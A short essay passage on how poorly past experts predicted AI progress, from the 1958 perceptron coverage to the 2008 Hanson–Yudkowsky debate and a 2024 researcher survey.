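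Neither version describes what people expected before the outcome was known. In 1958 The New York Times reported that the U.S. Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In the 1970s most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky relied on neural networks in their 2008 debate. Hanson expected copies of human brains, and Yudkowsky imagined a program that rewrote its own code. Even in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the typical researcher in the survey Todd cites thought AI would need another thirty years to solve a great open problem in mathematics. Anyone who later presents the results of 2026 as the obvious next step in work that began with the perceptron will have to explain why so few people in the field expected them.
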